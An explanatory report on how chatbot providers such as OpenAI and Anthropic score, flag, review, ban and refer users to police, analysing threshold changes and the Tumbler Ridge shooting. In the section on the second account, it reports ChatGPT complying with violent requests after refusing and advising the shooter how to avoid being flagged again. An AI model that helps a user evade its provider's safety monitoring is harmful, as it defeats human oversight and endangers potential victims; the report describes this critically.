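# How flagged chatbot conversations reach human safety reviewers, and what happens next

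## How a flagged conversation reaches a human reviewer

Companies that run AI chatbots check conversations for signs of violence, self-harm, child abuse, fraud and other breaches of their rules. Software scans the conversations first, and people who work for the company read some of the ones it flags. These reviewers may find nothing wrong, or they may shut the user's account, notify a family member or, in a small number of cases, report the user to the police. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both work roughly this way.

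The practice became a public controversy in August 2025, when OpenAI mentioned it in a long blog post about mental health. Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, wrote that people were incensed that the company was scanning chats and might pass some to the police. By 2026 OpenAI also faced the opposite complaint. According to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*, British Columbia was suing the company, claiming it could have prevented a mass shooting; its safety team had flagged the shooter's conversations beforehand but had not alerted the police. Both complaints concern the same few steps and are hard to judge without knowing what happens at each one.

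### The reply and the monitoring

If a user types "I'm going to hurt him on Friday" into a chatbot, two processes start at about the same time, and people often mistake them for one.

One of them is a language model, the program that generates the chatbot's reply within seconds. Its training largely determines what sort of reply it gives. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. The Tuesday user has asked for none of these, so there is little to refuse. The chatbot is more likely to ask what has happened and try to calm things down.

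The provider also monitors conversations, mainly with a classifier, a model that scores text for a category such as violence or self-harm. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists prompts, the chatbot's answers and uploaded files among the things the company's automated tools check, so the reply to the Tuesday message may get a score too.

Because the systems are separate, the result of one does not determine the result of the other. A chatbot may refuse to reproduce a copyrighted novel even though no one would consider the user dangerous. A message that the monitoring system has flagged may get an ordinary, sympathetic answer, with no sign to the user that it was flagged. A transcript is therefore poor evidence of whether any of the provider's employees knew about the conversation, even if it shows repeated refusals.

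Classifiers can also affect the conversation itself. When one detects a likely attempt to generate spam or malware, for example, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing text that shapes how the model responds. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop Claude from responding at all. OpenAI's tools can likewise trigger a warning or block a reply. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, as CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) adds that several such endings may lead OpenAI to pause the account for a time. A user whose chat ends this way learns that it reached some limit, but not whether a person has read it.

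### From a score to a flag

Suppose the classifier gives the Tuesday message a violence score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score roughly measures how strongly the text resembles the examples of violent content the classifier learned from, not the probability that somebody will get hurt on Friday. It has no practical effect until the provider chooses a cut-off.

A score above the cut-off produces a flag, which marks a message, conversation or account as a possible breach of policy or sign of danger. The Tuesday message gets a flag if the cut-off is 0.80 but not if it is 0.90, and without a flag, it is very likely that no employee will ever see it. OpenAI says that in its work against child sexual exploitation, internal experts conduct a review only when a classifier flags potential abuse.

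Scoring takes seconds or less; OpenAI (2025) says that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. Some flags come later because a message that looks harmless alone may be worrying when read with others. OpenAI notes that certain risks only become clear from a pattern within a long conversation or across several. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reported in October 2025 that the company also concentrates on patterns of behaviour, rather than isolated interactions, when dealing with scams and covert influence campaigns.

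Someone who finds another person's shared chat alarming can also report it, even if no classifier has flagged it. OpenAI uses both automated systems and trained experts to review these reports.

### The queue and the people who read it

A flagged conversation then waits for human review, in which a person who works for the provider reads it. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older account of the company's enforcement work, describes both queuing and prioritising these reviews. A high score, or the mention of a particular day, might well move the Tuesday message forward, but the human stages would still be slower than the automated ones. They may take hours or longer, depending on how many conversations are waiting and how many reviewers are available. OpenAI's published account of its procedure sets no deadline for any of the human stages, which is a serious omission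 when a message mentions something due to happen on a particular day.

The first reviewer's main advantage over the classifier is context. The same seven words could come from an amateur boxer with an upcoming bout, or from a woman who pasted in a text message that frightened her. If the surrounding conversation is all about training and weigh-ins, the reviewer can dismiss the flag in a minute or two.

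Suppose instead that the user has been writing about a former colleague for the past week and has mentioned where the man parks his car. The reviewer can pass the case to specialists, who examine more of the account's history and try to judge how serious the danger is. Passing a case to a more senior or specialised stage is called escalation. The word also covers the earlier step from machine to reviewer, so a provider that says it "escalated" a conversation may mean only that a reviewer received it. Specialist investigation is slower than first review, and OpenAI reserves it for a limited subset of cases.

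The reviewers can still dismiss the case at this point, or they may ban the user's account. A ban can take effect almost immediately, but normally only the company and the user know about it, so it doesn't warn the former colleague. It may also stop the provider from seeing what the user is planning.

An alert to the family reaches someone who can check on the teenager in person. Constantin reports that since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. But alerts can fail. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) describes tests by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders led to only a handful of alerts. OpenAI says that much of the testing may have taken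 place before the parental controls were fully active.

The most serious outcome is a referral, in which the provider reports a case to police on its own initiative. The case must first meet the provider's threshold, which at OpenAI is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Anthropic can also refer cases. In a Florida case that Business Today describes, Claude's safety systems flagged an entry, and a human reviewer judged it a credible threat and reported it to law enforcement.

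A referral leads to further steps outside the company. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) relays a press account of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI gave information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his queries, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they had less context for judging his words than OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to have.

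### False positives and missed cases

Every stage of this process can produce false positives or missed cases. A false positive is a flag, ban or referral for someone who posed no danger. A missed case is a dangerous conversation that the system did not flag, that nobody read in time, or that somebody read without taking adequate action.

In a hypothetical case where we know the truth about each user, a cut-off of 0.80 flags 100 conversations. Five are dangerous and the other 95 are false positives. Reviewers reach four of the dangerous conversations in time and act properly on them. They open the fifth after the attack it described, so it counts as a missed case even though the classifier flagged it. Two more dangerous conversations score below 0.80 and never enter the queue, so the provider misses three of the seven dangerous conversations in total.

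A lower cut-off flags more of the dangerous conversations, but also many more harmless ones. Suppose that at 0.60 the system flags 300 conversations, including six of the seven dangerous ones. The provider has found one more real threat, but its reviewers have 200 more conversations to read, 199 of them from people who posed no danger. Unless the company adds staff, the longer queue could delay review of the other dangerous conversations and cause some to be missed. Raising the cut-off exposes fewer people's conversations to reviewers but leaves more threats unseen.

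The harm a false positive causes depends on how far it gets in the review process. When a reviewer dismisses a mistaken flag, someone at the company has still read a private conversation, quite possibly without the user ever finding out. A mistaken ban takes away a service the user may depend on. A mistaken referral can bring armed police to the home of someone who poses no threat. A provider can therefore reasonably accept many false positives when flagging conversations but very few when referring them to police. A single error rate for the whole process would hide this difference.

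A better classifier can ease the trade-off, which moving the cut-off cannot do. OpenAI has introduced an image classifier for child sexual abuse material whose risk scores help reviewers decide what to examine first. *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* (Kumari) reports an early internal finding that reviewers could look at 48 per cent fewer images and still catch about as many abusive ones as under the existing system. In the example above, an improvement of that size would leave 52 flags, including the same five dangerous conversations, and cut false positives from 95 to 47.

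It is not clear that threats in text would allow a similar gain. A trained reviewer can usually tell whether an image shows abuse by looking at it, but whether the Tuesday user meant what he wrote depends on facts outside the conversation. Even if nothing happened on Friday, he might have been dangerous and then changed his mind. Missed cases are even harder to count, because most unflagged conversations go unread. Anthropic says it uses human reviews partly to audit its automated systems, which should expose some of these errors, but a provider may first learn of others from the news.

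### Other reasons why people see chats

Companies also employ people to read conversations to improve their products. According to Business Today, contractors who reviewed the image editor in Microsoft's Copilot could see users' prompts, uploaded photographs and the resulting edits, some of them disturbing or potentially illegal. Their job was to assess whether the output was accurate, not to flag content. If the Tuesday message had turned up in this kind of work, a person would have read it without any safety review taking place.

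Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, lets users opt out of having their conversations used for training, except for conversations flagged for safety review. Anthropic may use those to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or advance safety research. A user can therefore lose some control over a conversation that was flagged by mistake, even if the reviewer dismisses the flag at once.

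Police can also initiate disclosure by requesting a user's records. If the former colleague grew frightened on Thursday and went to the police, officers could ask the provider for the user's records, whether or not the monitoring system had ever flagged the account. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that in the second half of 2025 the company disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, 146 of 224 non-content requests, which are made through legal process such as subpoenas, and one of ten emergency requests. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 content requests, 620 non-content requests and 28 emergency requests.

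These figures don't count referrals. OpenAI says it made "over 200" referrals in the third quarter of 2026, though Rijo points out that the company gave no earlier quarter for comparison and no breakdown by country or type of threat. Even so, that is more than the number of content requests OpenAI received in the preceding six months. OpenAI now seems to report users on its own initiative more often than governments ask for their conversations.

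### What to ask of a real case

The first question in a real case is whether the system flagged the conversation. If it did not, any fault lies with the classifier or the cut-off rather than the reviewers. If it did, the next question is whether a person read the conversation, and when. If a message sent on Tuesday threatens harm on Friday, a careful reading on Saturday is of very little use. The rule the reviewer had to apply also matters, because a reviewer who recognises a threat but may refer only imminent ones is in a different position from one who overlooks it. The last question is what the provider did, and whether that could have reached anyone able to intervene before Friday.

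## OpenAI's published review procedure, 2025–2026

OpenAI has described how it handles potentially violent users in three short blog posts, from August 2025, April 2026 and October 2026. The posts omit a lot, but they state the company's referral threshold, and its wording changed between the first post and the second.

### Three sentences in August 2025

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, after several cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. Most of the text explains how the chatbot should respond to users in distress, and only three sentences cover human review of threats to other people.

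When OpenAI detects users who are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team trained in its usage policies, which can take action, including banning accounts. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI may refer the case to police. When it published this procedure, OpenAI said it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy.

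OpenAI did not explain how it detected that someone was planning violence, how many people were on the "small team", or how soon a threat had to be to count as imminent. Elsewhere in the post, it admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated the content's severity, and said it was adjusting its cut-offs in response. That admission was about blocking content, not referrals, but a classifier that underrates threats of violence would cause missed cases in the same way.

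The public reaction was mostly about the police. Al-Sibai collected the objections in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Many readers thought armed officers would make a mental health crisis worse, and Al-Sibai pointed out that police had killed a man in such a crisis earlier that year. Others expected the monitoring to expand beyond threats to other people under pressure from governments and the public. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about criminal defence lawyers, who often have to write about crimes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called for ChatGPT conversations to have the kind of privacy people expect from a therapist, lawyer or doctor, which seemed hard to reconcile with the new announcement.

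Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the free speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, didn't blame the company for the policy, which he thought was the predictable result of lawsuits and press campaigns that had demanded guardrails.

Al-Sibai also asked how OpenAI would locate a user so that emergency responders could reach them, and how it would guard against swatting, in which someone poses as the victim and makes violent threats so that police raid the victim's home. Futurism asked OpenAI for more information but had received no reply by publication. OpenAI's fuller account the following April does not address either problem.

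### The procedure of April 2026

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without telling the police. By April 2026, OpenAI was being criticized for reporting too little, and on 28 April it published a description of its procedure, from the first automated check to the call to police.

OpenAI's procedure begins with several detection tools besides classifiers. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem before answering, so they may be able to weigh a whole conversation. Hash-matching converts a file into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known material. This works well for an abusive image that many people have shared before, but not for a newly typed threat. Blocklists, which are lists of prohibited items, have much the same limitation.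 Classifiers and reasoning models must therefore do most of the detection for messages like "I'm going to hurt him on Friday".

A human reviewer then reads the flagged message in the context of the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information, has them work in secure systems and holds them to confidentiality requirements. These measures protect users against careless or prying staff but do not help those who object to a stranger reading their conversation at all.

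The reviewer can find, among other things, that the activity breaks OpenAI's policies "and/or" that the user may carry out an act of violence. The distinction is useful because either finding can be true without the other. A user who tries to generate threatening letters for a harassment campaign breaks the rules, but might not intend to attack anyone. The man who wrote about Friday hasn't asked ChatGPT for any help, so it's debatable whether he has used the service "for" threats or violence, as the policies put it, but a reviewer can still find that he may be dangerous.

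The reviewer can also pass the case on for more detailed human review, dismiss it, or deprioritise it as low risk. If a deprioritised case stays open behind others that look more urgent, deprioritising it by mistake could have the same result as dismissing it by mistake, because nobody would look at the conversation again before Friday.

### Bans and appeals

If the reviewer finds an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. In August 2025 it had mentioned only "banning accounts". Under the April procedure, it may also ban the user's other accounts and take steps to detect and stop new ones. This matters because a ban on one account achieves little if the user can open another. How well the wider ban works depends on whether OpenAI can recognise the same person behind a new account, and the company gives no figures on that.

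OpenAI can ban people on fairly weak evidence. Its *Usage policies* (2026) allow it to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else", even if the danger isn't imminent. A reviewer may therefore be confident enough to ban somebody but not to call the police, in which case OpenAI cuts off a person it considers potentially violent and takes no further action.

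A banned user can appeal. OpenAI promises to review appeals "to confirm the outcome", which is poor wording for a process meant to find mistakes. It sets no deadline and does not say whether a different reviewer will handle the appeal or whether someone can contest a referral to the police. A successful appeal could restore the account, but the police would still have any information OpenAI had given them.

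OpenAI has published more detail about suspensions for requests involving child sexual abuse material. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, a suspended user receives an email that gives the reason, the length of the suspension and any steps available, with a link for appeals. An appeal does not automatically restore access, and OpenAI must conduct a separate review before permanently closing an account. Someone suspended by mistake would at least know why and for how long, and OpenAI could reasonably offer the same to users it suspends over violence.

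### Investigation and outside advice

OpenAI sends a case for in-depth investigation when it sees signs of potentially serious real-world harm. Investigators use structured criteria to assess the overall level of risk. This should make decisions more consistent, since investigators who answer the same questions about a case are less likely to reach opposite conclusions than those who rely on general impressions. But OpenAI does not list the criteria in the post, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight investigators give to a grievance compared with, say, a named victim.

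Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. It is not clear whether they read the conversations themselves or advise on a summary, or whether they can overrule anyone. They may know how people tend to behave before an attack, which a reviewer trained only in the usage policies probably would not. But they still have little to go on besides what the user typed, and unlike a clinician, they can't ask the user follow-up questions.

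The company can also notify a parent. In April, it announced that a feature was coming soon that would let it notify a contact chosen by an adult user. It reserves police referrals for cases involving danger to other people.

### The two referral tests compared

The August 2025 and April 2026 tests are each a single sentence, and they differ in almost every part.

| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
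| Basis for the decision | Human reviewers "determine" | Conversations "indicate" |
| Level of danger | "imminent threat" | "imminent and credible risk" |
| Type of harm | "serious physical harm to others" | "harm to others" |
| What OpenAI does | It "may refer" the case | It "notif[ies]" law enforcement |
| Target, means and timing | Not mentioned | The user need not state them explicitly |

Some of the changes make referral easier. The April test refers to "risk", which can exist without anyone having made a threat, and to "harm", which covers more than serious physical injury. Taken literally, the August test would exclude a user who planned to ruin a former partner's life through harassment, while the April test might include him. I would not put much weight on the change from "may refer" to "notify". It sounds like a commitment, but OpenAI introduces the whole passage by saying that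 it "may" contact others in some sensitive cases.

Adding "credible" has the opposite effect, because it gives reviewers a reason to reject an extravagant threat that the user has no apparent means of carrying out. But reviewers were probably already considering credibility in 2025, even though the August post left the word out. When OpenAI defended its handling of the Tumbler Ridge account in February 2026, it described its threshold as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others and said it had not identified credible or imminent planning, according to AM 920 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*.

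The more important change is that OpenAI now describes its referral criteria as flexible, because a user may pose an imminent and credible risk without ever explicitly discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. The August post did not list these details as requirements, but OpenAI's remark about the absence of credible or imminent planning suggests that reviewers had been looking for something close to a plan.

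The earlier message about Friday gives a time and a vague target, but no means. Under the August wording, a reviewer would have to decide whether "hurt" meant serious physical harm or a shove in the car park. The April wording might cover even a shove, if the risk were credible.

A user might write for a week about how a colleague has destroyed his life, ask what time the office empties, and mention that he has found a new home for his dog, without ever saying that he will do anything. A reviewer who needed a stated target, means and timing would find none of them and would not refer the case. The April criteria allow the reviewer to infer the danger from the whole conversation.

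The violence must still be imminent, so if the user hasn't given a date, the reviewer has to guess how near it is. The man with the dog might be planning an attack, or he might be about to resign and move abroad. This flexibility will let reviewers infer some plans that users keep to themselves, but it will also lead to referrals of people who had no plans.

OpenAI changed its practice before it published the April wording. In its February letter to Canada's AI minister, it said it had altered its referral protocol for violent activities over the previous several months. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026) reports that the company claimed on 26 February that the new rules would have sent the case to police. The change therefore came between the ban in June 2025 and late February 2026.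 As far as the posts show, OpenAI gave users no public notice when it took effect.

### October 2026: automatic action and a promised report

In OpenAI's April procedure, software flagged conversations and a person decided what to do about them. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced automatic chat endings and temporary account pauses, which allow software to impose small penalties on its own.

ChatGPT can end a chat while the user is still typing, whereas a reviewer may not open it for hours. But the software may mistake a crime novelist for someone with a fixation. If no reviewer reads the chat after it ends, the novelist may lose an afternoon's work for no reason, and a dangerous user may continue the conversation elsewhere.

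Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not define the warning signs that will make ChatGPT more cautious, and quotes the company as still working on how to recognise them "reliably". OpenAI had not yet introduced the notices it plans to send parents when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence. It was also restricting what ChatGPT tells all users about past mass attacks and their perpetrators. Constantin's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026) reports that users can still ask how attacks affected victims and communities. These restrictions apply to the chatbot's replies, so they could reduce the help a violent user gets without bringing more cases to reviewers.

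OpenAI also promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with an edition covering July to December 2026. According to Rijo, the report will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to safety problems, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". The company has promised to share "meaningful findings", which it will choose itself, but has not committed to publishing the number of bans, the number of chats ended automatically, or a breakdown of referrals by country.

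### The usage policies of November 2026

On 21 October, nine days before it promised the Community Safety Report, OpenAI had updated its usage policies with effect from 20 November 2026. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* lists four sets of changes, which cover the use of ChatGPT's output to train competing models; protections for children and high-stakes uses; national security and law enforcement customers; and companies that resell access to OpenAI's models. None of them concerns human review or reports to police, although the update would have been a natural place to put the referral test.

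The general prohibitions on threats, on terrorism or violence, and on developing, procuring or using weapons are the same as in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), as is the promise to "make things right" if the company makes a mistake enforcing its rules. The November version adds to or clarifies the protections for minors and prohibits violent roleplay involving them, but these provisions do not cover when a reviewer should call the police.

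In the new policies, OpenAI describes reporting only child sexual abuse to an outside body, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house. It warns users that they can lose their accounts for violence, but not that it might report them to police for it.

This also makes changes to the threshold hard to follow. The usage policies have a changelog going back to 2021, but it has no entry for the revised referral protocol. OpenAI could lower the threshold again without changing the policies. It should put the test in the usage policies, where users could see each change and the date it took effect.

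### From 15 to 30 a year to over 200 a quarter

Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that put the usual number of referrals at about 15 to 30 a year. That figure is the nearest thing to a baseline for the "over 200" referrals in the third quarter of 2026.

The earlier figure works out to between four and eight referrals a quarter, or one every 12 to 24 days. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made more than two a day. If the two figures count the same thing, the quarterly rate had risen to roughly 27 to 53 times its earlier level. They may not be comparable, because the earlier figure is an approximation from a newspaper's sources, while the later one comes from OpenAI, which doesn't explain whether two reports about the same user count once or twice. Differences in counting are still unlikely to explain most of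 a gap this large.

Rijo quotes OpenAI's claim that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". In support, the company links to two news stories, about the Brazilian farmer and a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two cases out of more than 200 cannot show how the rest turned out. The Brazilian case is also a doubtful example, since the accused man's lawyer denies his guilt.

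The number of referrals depends on how many conversations the system flags, what share of the flags reviewers read, and what share of the cases they read lead to a referral. A rise in any of these will raise the total, so a higher total is not proof that OpenAI has become much better at finding dangerous people.

The number of conversations a provider refers can rise because it flags more of them or because its reviewers apply a looser test, and the total alone doesn't show which happened. Suppose a provider flags 10,000 conversations in a quarter, reads them all and refers five, or one in 2,000. A year later it refers 200. It could have flagged 400,000 conversations and still referred one in 2,000, because it changed what it detects or has many more users. Or it could have flagged 10,000 again, with no change in detection, and referred one in 50 because managers told reviewers to apply a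 looser test.

OpenAI loosened its test for making referrals, which explains at least part of the rise in their number. The clearest example comes from its own statements about Tumbler Ridge. In June 2025 its systems had flagged the account and its staff had read the conversations, but OpenAI made no referral. The company says it would have made one under the revised rules, so the same account would have added one to the total without any improvement in detection. That referral might well have been the right decision, and many of the 200 might be too. OpenAI has given no figures that show how much of the rise comes from the looser test.

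Even an increase in the number of flags would not show that detection had improved, since a lower cut-off or more users would also raise it. We would also need to know how many flags were false positives and estimate how many dangerous conversations were missed. OpenAI could roughly estimate the number missed by having reviewers read a random sample of unflagged conversations, but this would intrude on many people who had done nothing to attract attention. Threats are also rare enough that even a large sample might contain none.

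The outcomes of the referrals are also missing. The 200 referrals may include 150 people who were preparing to hurt someone, or only 20. Police could report back whether they found a plan, found nothing, or never identified the user. These reports would be imperfect evidence, since a man who abandons his plan after officers visit may look just like a man who never had one, but they would still reveal a great deal about how often OpenAI sends police to the wrong person. OpenAI has reason to care about this because, according to Mint, it has argued that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family.

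OpenAI's transparency page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, but gives no figure for referrals over violence. The first Community Safety Report could include that figure, along with the flags, reviews, bans, successful appeals and police outcomes that would help readers interpret it. But the report will begin in July 2026, after the threshold changed, so readers won't be able to compare the old test with the new one unless OpenAI also publishes its figures for 2025.

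## Tumbler Ridge: an account banned but not reported to police

OpenAI banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, the Tumbler Ridge attacker, in June 2025 but did not report her to police. This is the best-known decision the company made under its old referral test. OpenAI has not published her conversations, so outsiders have to rely on its statements and on journalists, many of whose sources are anonymous.

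### The decision in June 2025

Van Rootselaar spent several days that June describing scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). OpenAI has confirmed that its automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the usage policies and whether to refer her to police.

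About a dozen employees debated the case, according to the Journal. Some wanted to alert the authorities, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's summary of the story. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral. However, the number of employees involved and their disagreement come from the Journal's anonymous sources.

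OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities". When the story broke, it told a Vancouver radio station that the activity had not met its threshold for a referral to police. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that the company also cited privacy and the distress an unannounced police visit could cause. OpenAI had therefore concluded that she was using ChatGPT to further violence, but not that she was about to commit any.

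In September 2026, Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) gave a little more detail about what she had written, based on material from her chat history and three unnamed sources. It reported that she had discussed a mass shooting at a shopping mall. It also reported that she later told ChatGPT she had named a famous real mall as the target and herself as the attacker, but claimed the scenario wasn't real. If that is accurate, OpenAI's reviewers had a target and an attacker but, as far as anyone has reported, no date.

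Tumbler Ridge is an unusual missed case because at least some of the people who read the conversations recognised the danger about eight months before the attack. A faster review queue or a lower cut-off for flagging conversations would have made no difference to the first account, because the case fell short of the threshold for referral to police.

### The attack and the disclosure

The local detachment of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, received a report of a shooter at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School at about 1.20 p.m. on 10 February 2026. B.C. RCMP's *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026) gives the official account. Officers arrived within two minutes and came under fire. Inside the school they found five pupils aged 12 or 13 and a 39-year-old educator dead, along with the shooter, Van Rootselaar, who appeared to have killed herself. Two more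 people were seriously injured. Van Rootselaar had already killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home.

The RCMP named her the following day. OpenAI began contacting the force two days after the attack, according to a CBC report that Mother Jones (2026) cited in April. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports that an RCMP spokesman confirmed the company had made contact after the shootings. The public did not learn about the banned account until 20 February, when the Journal published its story.

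### The second account

Six days later, OpenAI disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account. It said that it discovered the account only after her name was released, and that it then gave the account to the police. OpenAI has a system for recognising people who return after a ban, including those banned for violence, but it had not stopped her. The company did not say when she opened the second account or what she used it for.

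Mother Jones reported that she returned to ChatGPT soon after the ban and used the second account for about eight months, until the day of the attack. She discussed building and using firearms and homemade explosives, and fantasised about becoming a notorious killer. She also had ChatGPT write graphic stories about mass killings and uploaded images of extreme violence and of harm to herself. Her last exchanges were about earlier school shootings. ChatGPT refused some of her requests but sometimes complied after first refusing, and at one point it advised her on how to avoid being flagged again.

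OpenAI did not respond to Mother Jones's questions, and nobody has published the full chat history. Mother Jones's September article describes its sources only in general terms, although Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* says it does not describe them. Mother Jones's parent organisation is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason for some caution, but the article quotes the chats directly and at length. The police are in a better position to check the article. An RCMP spokesman told Global News that every company asked for data in the case had complied.

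It is still unclear whether OpenAI's systems flagged anything on the second account before the attack. Perhaps none of the conversations scored above the cut-off, or some did and a reviewer treated them as the work of a new user. OpenAI's statement that it later "discovered" the account fits either explanation. The company has promised to strengthen its detection of returning users and to periodically reassess the cut-offs its automated systems use for violence, which would cover both possibilities.

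Reviewers are supposed to consider a user's past behaviour. If someone has three worrying conversations in June and three more in September on the same account, a reviewer can see all six and may conclude that the person has become fixated. The same conversations look like they came from two people if they are split across two accounts. The ban had closed the only account with her history, so OpenAI could no longer see the pattern unless it linked the new account to her.

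According to Mother Jones, she told ChatGPT on the second account that OpenAI had banned her, and why. Any employee who read that message would have known that a user banned over violence had returned. But the chatbot can answer such a message without anyone at the company seeing it. A system that looked for users mentioning an earlier ban would catch some of these cases, but it would also flag many people complaining about a ban for spam.

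### What a ban achieves

A ban at least takes away a tool that may be helping a dangerous user with a plan or feeding an obsession, and some users presumably don't come back. Banning without reporting to police also avoids sending officers to the home of someone who was only writing a violent story.

Banning an account warns the user. Van Rootselaar received an email about the ban, so she knew OpenAI had noticed her and had the chance to become more careful. Her family, her school and the local police, who could have intervened, learned nothing.

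A threat assessment specialist with decades of experience, quoted anonymously by Mother Jones, said that people under investigation often work around account bans on various platforms and "keep going". Some will move to another company's chatbot, where the first provider cannot see them. An unnamed source in Canadian law enforcement thought that OpenAI had been trying to limit its corporate risk by cutting ties with her. That is speculation about the company's motives, but a ban on its own does protect the provider from further misuse of one account while leaving everyone else exposed to the user.

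OpenAI could have left the account open and monitored it to see whether the mall scenario developed into something more definite. But it would then have knowingly provided a service to someone it suspected of furthering violence, and if its reviewers had fallen behind, the result could have been worse than a ban. Combining a ban with a referral avoids this problem, because the police have what the provider has seen by the time it loses contact with the user. However, the police will also visit more people who pose no danger.

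### What the police already knew

The RCMP had dealt with Van Rootselaar for years. Deputy Commissioner Dwayne McDonald, who commands the force in British Columbia, said officers had gone to her home multiple times over concerns about her mental health. They had apprehended her more than once under the province's Mental Health Act, and in some cases she went to hospital, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). One of the visits was in 2023, after she started a fire while high on hallucinogenic mushrooms, according to Mother Jones.

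About two years before the attack, the police also seized firearms from the home. The lawful owner successfully petitioned for their return. CTV News notes that McDonald did not say when this happened.

B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) states that officers had never seized the main firearm they believed she used at the school, or the one they believed she used at home, so neither appears to have been among the returned guns. Three days after the attack, police did not know where the school weapon had come from.

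Van Rootselaar left other warning signs online. CityNews describes posts in which she wrote about psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters, and Castanet reports that she had used the gaming platform Roblox to create a simulation of a massacre in a shopping mall. OpenAI's reviewers had also read about a shooting in a mall. If the simulation already existed in June 2025, anyone who had seen both it and what the reviewers read would have had much more reason to worry than someone who had seen only one.

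OpenAI had the violent conversations but presumably didn't know about the hospital visits or the seized guns. The police knew about the visits and the guns but had not seen the conversations. Threat assessment teams, which bring together mental health and law enforcement specialists, exist largely to combine this kind of information, but nobody gave one the chance to do so here.

### Would a referral have prevented the attack?

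David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that from the outside it looked as if OpenAI "had the opportunity to prevent this horrific loss of life". Mother Jones wrote in April that it was "difficult to know" whether a report to police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Evidence since then supports Mother Jones's more cautious view.

A referral would probably have told the police something new, and Canadian law would have let them act on it. Under section 117.04 of the Criminal Code, officers can seize a person's firearms, even without a warrant, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that possessing them endangers that person or others. A judge then reviews the seizure and can ban the person from possessing firearms for up to five years. McDonald believed that Van Rootselaar's own firearms licence had expired in 2024, so officers could also have checked whether she had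 access to guns that others in the house were storing.

The police could also have apprehended her again under the Mental Health Act. CTV News says someone in this position can leave hospital after 72 hours, following an assessment. Unless it led to lasting treatment, a short stay in June would have done little to stop an attack in February, but a long prohibition order would still have been in force. The order would not have physically stopped her from getting a gun, but it would have given the police grounds to act if they had found her with one.

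But the police had already used both kinds of power on this household without ending the danger. A referral would have changed the result only if they had then responded differently or more persistently. Michael German, a former FBI agent who has long worked on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have often failed to respond properly to reports they did receive.

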